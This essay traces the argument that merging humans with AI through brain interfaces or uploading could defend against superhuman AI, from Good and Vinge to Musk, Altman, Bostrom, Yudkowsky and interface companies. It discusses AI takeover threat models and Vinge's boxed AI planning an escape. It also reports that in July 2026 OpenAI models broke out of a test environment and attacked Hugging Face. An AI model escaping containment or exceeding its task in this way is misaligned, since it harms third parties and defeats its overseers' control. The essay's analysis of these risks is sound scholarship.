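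1. Nobody will stop the development of superhuman AI.
2. If people and such an AI remain separate powers, they will come into conflict.
3. Joining people to the AI removes the separation, and the conflict with it.

The premises came from several writers over about fifty years, and not all of these writers thought that merging would make anyone safer.

### Good's docile machine

The fear that machines will take control is older than the idea of merging with them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's remark of 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how this might happen. A machine that is good enough at design can design a better one, and Good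 called the result an "explosion". He thought it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine with average human ability, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for only double the cost.

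Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. He takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect us to work out how to control the machine ourselves. If so, the condition helps little, because we could trust instructions only from a machine that was already docile.

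Good's safeguard depended on the machine's aims and did not involve connecting it to anyone's brain. He later lost confidence, and in a 1998 biographical note, which his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave to Barrat, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Vinge looks for a safer road

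Vinge (1993) had already published the argument from competition in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build it in a computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the natural brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

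Vernor Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody would prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also did not expect people to keep control afterwards. He dismissed I. J. Good's hope that such a machine would be a useful servant, writing that it would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

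Vinge considered two ways of restraining the machine and saw problems with both. The first was to lock it up and examine its results before using them. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Each week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

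That left making people more intelligent. Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was very likely easier to achieve than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Most of the projects he proposed needed no surgery. They included better tools for group work over networks and human-computer teams at chess tournaments, an idea Kasparov tried in León five years later. He thought a brain link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-speed path to an adult brain looked so difficult that he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might develop around the electrodes.

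Vinge did more than any other writer to present human-machine links as an alternative to AI, but he did not recommend them as a defence. He admitted that he had hoped to find a clearly safer approach among these proposals and had not. He said only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. He worried that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that humans' evolutionary baggage, which his friend Gannis also warned about, might make an amplified person more dangerous than a mind designed from scratch.

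### Warwick's warning and Hawking's remedy

Before his first implant, Kevin Warwick warned about the danger of machines but offered no remedy. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), he predicted that people would live under machines as slaves, farm animals or perhaps pets. He used the example of an automated defence system to answer the objection that we could always switch the machines off. An army that shut down its system during a war would be at the mercy of an enemy that left its own running.

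Two years later, Warwick proposed a remedy. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) quotes him as saying that people had to connect machine intelligence to the human brain in some way, and that "It's a race against time." He hoped that his implants might help to save the world. His evidence for the danger was slight. One of his small wheeled robots had learned to move around a pen in Reading and then, over the Internet, trained another robot in Buffalo to do the same. Warwick concluded that robots do more than their programmers tell them to. But a robot's learning to avoid walls is not evidence that it would try to rule people. In December 2000, the committee of Britain's largest AI society accused him in Times Higher Education of distorting the field's image.

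In his 2000 essay "Cyborg 1.0", Warwick warned that without links to machines humans would become "second-class citizens", but he said his project offered them only a chance "to hang in there a bit longer".

Hawking was a far more famous advocate of the idea. In an interview with the German magazine Focus, which AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reported on 1 September, he proposed two responses to the danger that computers might take over. He said we should pursue genetic engineering if we wanted biological systems to stay ahead of electronic ones, and develop direct connections between brain and computer as quickly as possible, "so that artificial brains contribute to human intelligence rather than opposing it".

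The Daily Telegraph printed a second interview on 17 October, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (2001). Hawking repeated his sentence about the brain almost word for word, saying that we urgently need such connections "so that computers can add to human intelligence rather than be in opposition". But he now gave less weight to genetic engineering. It would take about 18 years to see the effect of a change to a child's genes, while computers doubled in speed and memory every 18 months, which is 12 doublings, or a 4,000-fold improvement, per human generation. In the first interview he had spoken of keeping biology superior, but the figures in the second make that look hopeless.

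Hawking did not explain in either interview why a connected computer would stop opposing people. In *Hawking*, a report for the Independent on the Focus interview, Carrell (2001) paraphrased the idea as wiring computers to the brain "so they remain tools under human control". This goes beyond the words AP quotes, because an artificial brain could add a great deal to someone's intelligence without that person controlling it.

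Kurzweil (2001) replied on 5 September in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. He called genetic engineering unrealistic because machines would surpass human ability before the first engineered children grew up. He welcomed the brain link as "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", but said even this would keep pace with AI only until around mid-century. After that, the hybrid mind would be more than 99.999 per cent nonbiological, and the biological part would be "pretty trivial".

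Kurzweil did not mind that the machine part would do almost all the thinking, because he regarded it as derived from human intelligence and therefore as the next step in our own evolution. But his admission is a serious problem for anyone who wants merging to be a defence against AI. If the living brain supplies less than a thousandth of one per cent of the thinking, its owner may have no more say over the rest than a person with no link to the machine.

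### Musk's house cat and Altman's two species

Musk took up the argument at the Code Conference in California in June 2016. According to Trusted Reviews, he said that at any rate of progress in AI, people would be "left behind by a lot". Even if the AI was benign, he said, people would be like a pet or a house cat to it. Business Insider's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI* (2016) describes his solution, a digital "AI layer" for the brain. It would connect through a neural lace, which doctors might insert through the jugular vein instead of opening the skull.

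ScienceAlert reports that Musk compared the new layer's relation to the brain with the way the cortex works with the limbic system, a set of deeper structures involved in emotion and motivation. The cortex and the limbic system share a body that neither can survive without, and Licklider's fig tree and its insect also need each other. But an AI layer that runs on outside computers could keep running without its owner, and Musk did not say what it would need a person for.

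In Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that the problem was mostly bandwidth, the speed of the connection between a person and their "digital version". According to TechSpot, he estimated that people type on a phone at about 10 bits a second, while computers communicate with each other at about a trillion. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying that a faster interface would help to achieve "a symbiosis between human and machine intelligence" and "maybe" solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep a superhuman AI doing what people want, and the usefulness problem is what purpose people would have once machines do everything better.

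A faster link might help a little with usefulness, but it would not shorten the time a person needs to think, just as it would not for DARPA's commanders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already raised a similar difficulty in 2014. Speed seems less likely to help with control, because faster communication does not resolve a conflict of goals, just as two governments with an excellent telephone line can remain enemies. A fast link that also writes to the brain would give a hostile AI a new way to influence the person using it.

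Later that year Altman, who was already working on OpenAI, made the fullest case for merger in *The Merge*. He wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, since scientific advances eventually come if the laws of physics allow them. He described people and AI as two species that would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He thought a merge was therefore "probably our best-case scenario", because it would create "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, people might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, then hands over to the main system.

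Altman was much less definite about what merging involves. We might plug electrodes into our brains, he wrote, or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. But he was describing algorithms that control their users, which is the outcome he wanted to avoid. Becoming close friends with a chatbot would also leave two parties who could come into conflict. Existing forms of merger leave people and AI separate, and a form that would make them one team is still hypothetical.

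Both men went on to back companies that develop brain interfaces, Musk with Neuralink and Altman with Merge Labs.

### Racing something that cannot be stopped

Altman's appeal to physics is a weak reason to think that nobody can stop superhuman AI. Physics presumably allows human cloning, but no one is known to have done it in the thirty years since scientists cloned a sheep. Vinge's argument from competition is better, because armies and companies have much more to gain from AI than from clones.

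The philosopher Émile Torres believes that there is still time, and in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) calls for boycotts, protests and pressure on politicians to regulate AI companies. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay published by Hyperdimensional in early 2024, an advocate of merging had argued that a firm limit on AI would require governments to be ready to use violence anywhere in the world to police software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Otherwise, a world body would have to control every AI data centre, or somebody would have to destroy them. These are good reasons to expect a limit to be costly and dangerous to enforce, but they do not make one impossible, and a large data centre is much easier to find than a copied file.

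Altman ended by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments can coordinate on how to merge, they might also be able to coordinate on delaying AI. A defensive merger needs time above all, because the brain links have to be ready by the time the AI is. The more firmly someone believes that AI cannot be slowed, the more they should expect the links to come too late.

Competition also makes a merger hard to sustain. Vinge argued that rivals would discard any rule that made their machines less capable. They would have the same reason to discard a human brain that slowed their machines down, just as chess players stopped letting a person choose between the engines. A defender of merging can reasonably reply that the person need only set the goals, which does not have to happen at machine speed. But a person could do that with a keyboard, without merging.

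### Do separate powers have to fight?

Altman's prediction of conflict assumes that an AI would want to dominate. Good had said that the outcome depended on the aims people gave the machines. A separate machine with the right aims would not be an enemy.

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about the breach, did not think it showed an independent intelligence. He said the models had not set their own goals and OpenAI could still shut them down. His point counts against seeing AI as a rival species. But the attack also shows that an AI can harm people without aiming to rule them, by pursuing a task they gave it in a way they did not foresee. A brain link would help in such a case only if the person using it noticed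 what the system was doing and understood it in time.

Vinge doubted that people could make a superhuman machine safe, but his argument was about rules that restrict what a machine can do. It is less convincing when applied to a machine whose own goal is to help people. His remark about evolution also weakens the case for merging, because if a designed mind could be kinder than ours, merging would add human competitiveness to a machine that might have been better without it. The best reply is that we at least know human motives, whereas the motives of a new kind of mind might be worse than ours in ways nobody could anticipate.

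The Hyperdimensional essay argues for augmentation without assuming a hostile AI. It expects everyone to direct the equivalent of a company of AI workers, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, which might interact in ways that no one understands in detail. It says augmenting our brains is "likely the only way" to keep up with the resulting flood of information and invention. The essay is mainly about devices worn outside the body, such as headphones that could one day read brain waves, and concedes that a better user interface might be enough. This argument is easier to defend than Altman's and has more in common with Engelbart's case for augmentation, but the augmentation it describes would offer little protection against a hostile AI.

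### The people left out

Vinge's worry about a sinister elite applies even if every technical problem can be solved. Anyone who did not merge would still face a superhuman power, and that power would have human ambitions.

Warwick, who favoured implants, described this outcome more bluntly than most critics. In his 2000 essay, he thought it likely that cyborgs would look down on humans who had not yet "evolved". In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* (2008), he predicted that people who refused implants would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. Boran's *Where man and machine will meet* reports that he asked why augmented people should listen to the others at all, and that he conceded, "Potentially this will split society." On this account, a merger would still leave two powers in conflict, but they would be people with implants and people without them.

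The usual reply is that the technology should be available to everyone. Vinge noted that losers today often adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises, so much of our inherited deadliness may be unnecessary. The Hyperdimensional essay cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century observer of American democracy, who thought equality limits what each person can achieve when every career is open to everyone. Powers that seem extraordinary now may likewise matter less once everybody has them.

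Universal access would weaken the elite, but it would create a problem for anyone who does not want to merge. The essay's author trusts individuals to decide for themselves and hopes they will be able to opt out, but worries that they may not be. If people need a link to keep up, someone who declined might be unable to find work, like the people without sockets in Delany's *Nova*.

Even a merger of everyone might not produce Altman's single team. People already share languages, networks and sometimes households, and they still fight. A connection would reliably end conflict only if it joined minds so closely that they no longer had separate interests. Vinge thought this possible. He wrote that at very high bandwidth, minds could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that the speed of a connection might even determine what counts as a separate self. A merger that deep might well end the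 conflict, but no separate people would be left for it to protect.

### Extinction by another name

Vinge had seen this difficulty in the best case he imagined, in which humans become their own successors. A mind that lives for thousands of years without growing would end up like a repeating tape loop, so it has to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with the person it had been.

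Torres takes this doubt further in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, another 2026 essay, for Truthdig. Torres argues that merging with AI would replace humanity with a different, digital species. On this view, Altman is saying that the only way to avoid extinction is to go extinct. Torres quotes a 2016 interview in which Altman said that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was to upload our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In 2018 Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up, to have his brain digitised after his death. In 2026 he told The New Yorker that winning would mean that "people crazy uplevel".

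These quotations show that Altman finds uploading attractive, but not that he regards it as the only real merger. His 2017 essay mentions electrodes and chatbots instead. Torres also writes that, according to Altman, people who refuse to merge will be enslaved. In the passage Torres quotes, Altman says that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a future without a merger, and did not mention people who stay out of one.

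Whether Torres is right about extinction depends on the kind of merger. Someone with an electrode in the motor cortex is still human by any ordinary standard. With uploading, the answer depends on whether the program is the same person, a question that Moravec's robot surgeon example left open. If it is not, everyone who uploads dies. If it is, *Homo sapiens* could still disappear, though uploading would kill nobody. People who care about the species would object to that, while those who care only about particular persons might not.

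Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has begun, but is alarmed by it. Torres asked a class of 350 students at Case Western Reserve University whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This does not show that most of them had done it, because they could all have been thinking of the same few students. Torres's comparison with brain damage is more interesting, because students who can no longer work without AI might experience its sudden loss as a serious, if reversible, injury, much as Clark and Chalmers's Otto would if his notebook were stolen. Such dependence is a merger in one sense, but it does not protect the students against AI risk, because it gives them no influence over what the AI does.

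Altman's recent statements differ. In a 2025 blog post he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and not "entities to replace them". Torres takes the later statement as an attempt to calm a public worried about layoffs. It also returns to Engelbart's vocabulary. If AI remains a tool, there is no second species to fight or merge with, and the 2017 argument for merging is unnecessary. But Altman was stating what his company wants to build, and Vinge claimed that a machine far more intelligent than people would not remain their tool, whatever its builders wanted.

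## What early AI-risk researchers made of brain interfaces

Vinge doubted that a superhuman machine would remain anyone's tool, and from 2000 researchers began to work on the problem full-time. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2005 Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both men came to the subject through transhumanism and did not object in principle to altering the brain. They also thought superhuman AI might kill everyone, so they had good reason to hope a merger would work. Yet they and most of the researchers around them ranked brain interfaces low as a route to superhuman intelligence.

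### Yudkowsky on the order of arrival

Some people who feared AI wanted to make humans more intelligent first. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that we should ask whether this is possible before asking whether it is desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option we do not have.

Yudkowsky deliberately chose an extreme case, in which engineers scan a person's brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade the copy until it is far more intelligent than any human. The computer would need much more computing power than the brain, because it would have to simulate every accidental detail of its biology that affects thought. Before anyone could scan a whole brain this way, researchers would have had years of detailed pictures of its circuits to learn from. To upgrade the copy, they would also have to understand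 what the brain's larger systems do and how each contributes to intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would almost certainly have used this computing power and knowledge to build an AI first. He compared the project to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the 747.

The brain is also hard to upgrade because it did not evolve to be upgraded. Its parts have adapted to work together within narrow limits, and even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can bring on schizophrenia. Yudkowsky feared that a greatly augmented person might go insane and be clever enough to build a dangerous AI.

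In *The Wisdom of Nature*, published the same year (2008), Bostrom and Sandberg considered why evolved systems are so hard to improve. For any proposed enhancement, they suggested asking why evolution had not already produced it. A good answer might be that the enhancement uses energy our ancestors had to save, whereas many people now have more food than they need. Electronic implants do well on this test because evolution had no wires or batteries to work with, but that does not guarantee that a brain could use them.

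Yudkowsky's argument about the order of arrival is convincing for uploading but weaker for brain interfaces. He acknowledged that connecting computers usefully to brains would take only part of the technology that uploading needs, and the same is true of building an AI, so either could come first. He also had more practical reasons for expecting enhancement to come late. He thought regulators would probably refuse to approve the experiments, and even a genius needs years to learn a field. An enhancement would also have to make someone more intelligent than anyone alive, because raising an average person's IQ to 140 would achieve little that searching for existing talent could not.

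He admitted he was not very confident that safe AI was easier than human augmentation, and said he might change jobs if someone found an easy, safe and powerful enough method of augmentation. But he would not stop working on AI safety in the meantime. If safety researchers waited for augmented people to solve the problem and AI arrived first, the result could be fatal. If they kept working and augmented people arrived first, they would have lost little. This argument gives safety researchers a good reason not to wait, even if enhancement is fairly likely to come first, but it doesn't give other people a reason to stop developing implants.

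### Bostrom's case against the implant

Bostrom considered brain interfaces directly in *Superintelligence* (2014). *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an illustrated guide on the web forum LessWrong, drew a long discussion in which readers quoted and disputed the passage. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Brain surgery is risky, so a healthy person would need a large benefit to justify an implant.
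2. Healthy people can get most of the possible benefits from a computer outside the body, using their senses and muscles.
3. Sending information into the brain faster would not make people think much faster, because the limit is how quickly the brain can make sense of it.
4. To raise that limit, engineers would have to upgrade almost the whole brain. A device that could do this would amount to a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull.
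5. Nor can people avoid the work of understanding by copying knowledge straight from one mind to another, because each brain represents meaning in its own way.
6. Brain interfaces are therefore unlikely to produce superintelligence.

To support the first premise, Bostrom cited a study of Parkinson's patients treated with electrodes deep in the brain. The patients did worse than controls in verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. One LessWrong reader replied that electrodes on the brain's surface would be less invasive, but conceded that they could also do less.

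The second and third premises rest partly on the capacity of the eye, which can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second. Suppose a lawyer has to read a 100,000-word case file. As plain text, the file is about 5 million bits, which at that rate would pass through the eye in half a second. At 250 words a minute, however, she will take nearly seven hours to read it. A faster link could reduce the time she spends calling up documents or asking for every mention of a certain date. But even if a device put the whole file into her brain at once, she would still have to think through what it meant, including whether two witnesses contradict each other and which of them to believe.

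The comparison overstates how well the eye takes in text, since the eye sees only a few words sharply at a time and has to keep moving along the line. Another reader of the guide made a similar point, calling vision a poor way to take in bulk text. Software that flashes words one after another in the same place removes the need for these eye movements and lets people read faster, but at high speeds they understand less. This supports Bostrom's view that comprehension is the main limit.

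Bostrom's figure for the eye also covers only input. The reader who preferred surface electrodes estimated that people send out only a few bits a second, and suggested starting with output. Musk later made a similar complaint about the speed of typing on a phone. Bostrom had already considered output in the book, arguing that a device that picked up inner speech would give a healthy person roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software provide without surgery. That is a good answer for anything people can put into words, but it is less convincing for a melody or the shape of a sculpture, which someone may be able to imagine but not describe, though nobody knows how much of such an image a machine could recover.

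In the same discussion, a reader suggested that an implant would help human-computer chess teams, because a player could have a move checked within milliseconds instead of typing it in. Another guessed that this would matter only in the fastest games. But by 2013 other chess enthusiasts had noticed that, at those speeds, the human's help might already do more harm than good.

For the fifth premise, Bostrom contrasted brains with computers, which can exchange files because they share standard formats. Brains probably represent concepts through large, overlapping patterns of activity, and which neurons represent a concept depends on a person's experience. A banker and someone who has lost a house to the bank will have different patterns for "mortgage". People get around this by using a shared language. An interface that bypassed language would have to translate between two brains in real time,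 which Bostrom thought was probably as hard as building a human-level AI.

Bostrom considered the reply that the brain might do the translating itself by learning to use a new input, as an infant learns to see. He asked why, in that case, the information could not simply be shown to the eye or played to the ear. This objection is hard to answer for information from outside the body, but it does not cover another experiment he described. Researchers used a chip to connect two neighbouring areas of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The chip had learned to recognise the patterns for "left lever" and "right lever", and by sending an especially clear version of the correct one, it made the rat remember better than it normally could. A screen could have shown the rat the answer but not strengthened its memory. Bostrom called the experiment a technical tour de force, but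 asked whether the method would work for more than two memories and whether it would benefit people, who can write things down.

### Exocortex and integration

The Finnish researchers Sotala and Valpola had already published a much more hopeful assessment. Their paper *Coalescing Minds* (2012) proposed an "exocortex", a prosthetic extension of the brain that would work with it as seamlessly as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people could connect their devices, which might help them communicate better or, at the extreme, merge their minds into one. Sotala and Valpola call this joining of two separate brains a reverse split-brain operation, after the surgery that treats severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres between the brain's two halves. After that surgery, each half can respond to things the other has not seen.

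An exocortex might also be the easiest route to uploading. As the biological brain aged, more and more of the person's memory and personality would move into the device. Sotala and Valpola acknowledged that this might fail if the device were too small, or if it could not take over the functions of the brain's deeper structures. Even then, the device might still join people's minds.

This proposal avoids part of Bostrom's argument. An exocortex would add capacity for thinking, so the limit in his third premise would not apply. Two connected brains might also gradually learn a common code, which would answer his fifth premise. His fourth is harder to answer, because an artificial cortex good enough to make someone much more intelligent would already be close to an AI. A reader of the LessWrong guide replied that engineers might for a time be able to reproduce some parts of the brain but not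 others, and that a hybrid would then be better than either a person or a machine. That is plausible, since there was a period when a person and a computer together played better chess than either alone, and people might use a similar period to oversee early AI systems.

Sotala and Valpola thought existing implants probably fell short of joining minds by several orders of magnitude, but that closing the gap was a matter of scaling up and improving current techniques. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of a brain, while Columbia's recent chip can record from only 1,024 electrodes at once. More connections alone might not be enough, because the two halves of a brain grow up together and nobody knows whether two adult brains could learn to work as one.

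In a 2010 essay on the Singularity, Chalmers, the philosopher who had helped invent Otto and his notebook, described four possible futures for people in a world with superhuman AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Integration, or merger, would mean that people became superintelligent themselves. He took this possibility seriously, but in an extract from the essay, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, he writes that to match machines in the long run, we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain gradually or by scanning it into a computer. A brain link could therefore be only a temporary stage. Kurzweil had told Hawking much the same, though he was more cheerful about the prospect than most people would be.

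Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later surveyed proposals for dealing with AI risk. Their 2015 survey put merging with machines under human enhancement, one of the "societal" responses, which also included regulating AI research and giving it up. The survey separated societal responses from attempts to confine an AI or build one with safe goals. The classification makes sense because merging changes the people who have to deal with an AI but does not by itself make the AI safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered whether enhanced people would remain human, and whether competition would change them further.

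### What better decoders and more electrodes have changed

Since 2014, researchers have made the most progress in getting words out of the brain. Bostrom wrote of patients who typed a few words a minute. In 2023, two groups in California decoded the attempted speech of paralysed women at 62 and 78 words a minute. This is a great advance for people who cannot speak. But ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute, so Bostrom's comparison with a microphone still holds for everyone else.

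Learned decoders have also weakened the premise about private codes. These programs learn from examples how brain activity relates to meaning, so their designers need not understand how the brain represents a thought. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas used brain scans to recover the gist of stories people were hearing. The decoder needed about 16 hours of recordings from each listener and was of little use on anyone else, much as Bostrom would have predicted. By 2025 the same laboratory could adapt a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans taken while the person watched silent films. People's codes evidently have enough in common for a program to translate roughly between them.

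Bostrom had expected that anyone who understood the brain well enough to build such a translator could use that knowledge to build an AI. Instead, AI improved without much of that knowledge, and researchers then used language models to help build the decoders. This undermines Bostrom's account of how the two technologies were connected, but supports Yudkowsky's guess about which would come first. AI agents now carry out research tasks that take people days, while no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent.

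These decoders only read from the brain. Nobody has written a new concept or skill into a person's brain, and doing so would require more than running a decoder backwards, because the brain would have to connect the new material to everything else the person knows.

Adding more electrodes has done little to address the point about thinking speed. Columbia's chip can transmit far more data than anyone has decoded from it, and even with better decoders, its user would need time to think.

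The memory prosthesis has worked better than Bostrom's sceptical questions suggested it might. The DARPA-funded trial of 2018 showed that well-timed stimulation can improve people's memory, and for more than two items. But nobody has compared such a device with a notebook, and the patients already had electrodes for medical reasons, so the trial does not show whether a healthy person should accept the surgery.

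### The turn to biological enhancement

Bostrom was never against enhancement as such. In 2014 he considered genetic selection much more promising than implants, and estimated how much prospective parents could raise a child's expected IQ by choosing among embryos. His figures imply a simple formula:

expected gain ≈ 7.5 points × expected lead of the best embryo over the average, in standard deviations

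The best of 10 embryos should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 11.5 IQ points. The best of 100 should be about 2.51 above it, a gain of only 18.8 points. Repeating the selection over generations would raise intelligence further. Laboratories might one day do this without waiting for children to grow up, by turning stem cells from each chosen set of embryos into eggs and sperm for the next. Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 10 for ten generations could add up to 130 points. All these figures assume complete knowledge of the common genetic variants that affect intelligence, which nobody has. The children would also need at least twenty years to grow up, so he did not expect much effect on society before the middle of the century.

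Interest in this route grew as AI improved. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, ranked the options in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He argued that nobody alive can work out how to make superhuman AI safe, and that the only way forward is to create many people who can. He wanted them to be seven standard deviations above the mean in problem-solving ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

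Benson-Tilsen dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce", because programmers do not know what a computer should do to a brain's signals to improve the person's thinking. He has more hope for electronic links between areas of one brain, or between two brains, since neurons at both ends might learn to use them. But implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, he writes, and a large effect within one brain would probably need more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it worth trying soon, although he doubts it would make them much better at philosophy.

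His first choice is germline engineering, which would give a child many genetic variants associated with high IQ. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, so a person's score and IQ have a correlation of about a third. If laboratories could select for a score 10 standard deviations above the average, the expected gain would be:

10 × 1/3 × 15 IQ points = 50 points

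That is about 3.3 standard deviations, less than half of what he wants. The estimate also assumes that the scores still predict IQ far beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. He says the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to give a laboratory-made cell the chemical marks on its DNA that allow a healthy baby to develop. The child could not consent to any of this. Enhanced people might also be dangerous. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, someone rewrote Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine with "person" in place of "machine", and kept the condition about docility.

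Carl Shulman, who had worked on the embryo estimates with Bostrom, doubts that either genes or implants will be ready in time. The web essay *We have to Upgrade* had called for human enhancement as a response to AI. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), Shulman replied that genetic engineering would take decades to work, and that the available enhancements would not let people keep up with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months. The AI would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so a cyborg would soon be, in effect, an AI system. Enhancement would have to be useful earlier, by helping people make better decisions about the first such systems.

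Shulman also saw little sense in using a brain interface to control an AI. He reasoned that nobody should give brain access to an AI they distrust, and that a helpful one would understand ordinary speech. He found a political use more plausible: if American and Chinese leaders agreed to a treaty on AI, a device that read their brains might let each side check that the other was telling the truth. This would require a reliable lie detector, which nobody has built, but it would help with AI risk without making anyone more intelligent.

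Yudkowsky also returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Their answer is a flat no. They compare the attempt to using 1908 technology to build cyborg horses that could compete with the Model T. Like Bostrom, they point out that screens already put information into the brain very well. They add that even if people could download experience and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

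Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think humanity should enhance human intelligence. Smarter humans could not compete with a superintelligence, but they might find a way to avoid having to compete. Bostrom and Shulman expect genetic methods to take so long that this hope depends on AI being delayed for decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares do call for a halt to AI research. They warn that without a halt, even progress on brain interfaces could backfire. If neuroscientists began to discover how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before anyone could use them to enhance people.

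## Technology companies and brain interfaces since 2016

Several technology entrepreneurs began spending heavily on brain interfaces while most AI-risk researchers ranked them low. Paradromics and CTRL-labs started in 2015, and Kernel, Neuralink and Openwater in 2016. Facebook announced its own project in 2017.

Technology companies took up brain interfaces around 2016 partly because academic groups had done the hardest groundwork. Since 2004 these groups had shown that paralysed people could move cursors and robot arms using electrodes in the brain, but the volunteers needed a cable through the skin and a cart of equipment. Turning this into a product looked like an engineering problem. DARPA had paid for much of the research and was offering more money. Paradromics won up to $18 million from its million-neuron programme, and Regina Dugan, who announced Facebook's project, had once run the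 agency. Consumer technology had also made a few people rich enough to fund years of work without sales. Bryan Johnson, who had sold his payments company to PayPal for $800 million, promised Kernel $100 million.

Fear of AI motivated Elon Musk most. Johnson also thought people would have to improve themselves to keep up with machines. But Facebook and CTRL-labs mainly wanted to replace the keyboard and touchscreen, and Paradromics wanted to build a medical device.

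| Project | Early claim | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 2016: a memory implant, first for patients and later to raise intelligence | A helmet that measures blood oxygen, for research |
| Facebook | 2017: typing 100 words a minute from the brain without surgery, in about two years | Project ended in 2021 |
| CTRL-labs | 2017: control of computers through nerve signals at the wrist | Facebook bought it in 2019; wristband on sale since 2025 |
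| Openwater | 2017: a wearable scanner, and telepathy in about eight years | Portable medical devices; no telepathy |
| Neuralink | 2017: a product for severe brain injuries in about four years | More than 30 people in trials; nothing on sale |
| Paradromics | 2017: a high-capacity implant to restore speech | Permission for a speech trial in 2025; nothing on sale |

### Reading the brain through the skull

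Kernel began with the memory chip from the rat experiment that Bostrom had called a technical tour de force. Theodore Berger, who had led the chip's development, became Kernel's chief scientist, but he and Johnson parted within months. By 2020 the company had given up surgery. Its Flow helmet shines pulses of near-infrared light through the skull and measures the light that comes back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and active parts of the brain draw in oxygen-rich blood, so the helmet can show which areas near the surface have been active. Researchers can use it, for example, to compare a person's brain activity before and after taking a drug.

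Blood flow responds to brain activity too slowly for typing. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the delay at one to two seconds. A better sensor would not remove the delay, because it comes from the body. At 100 words a minute, each word lasts 0.6 seconds, so the responses to two or three words would overlap.

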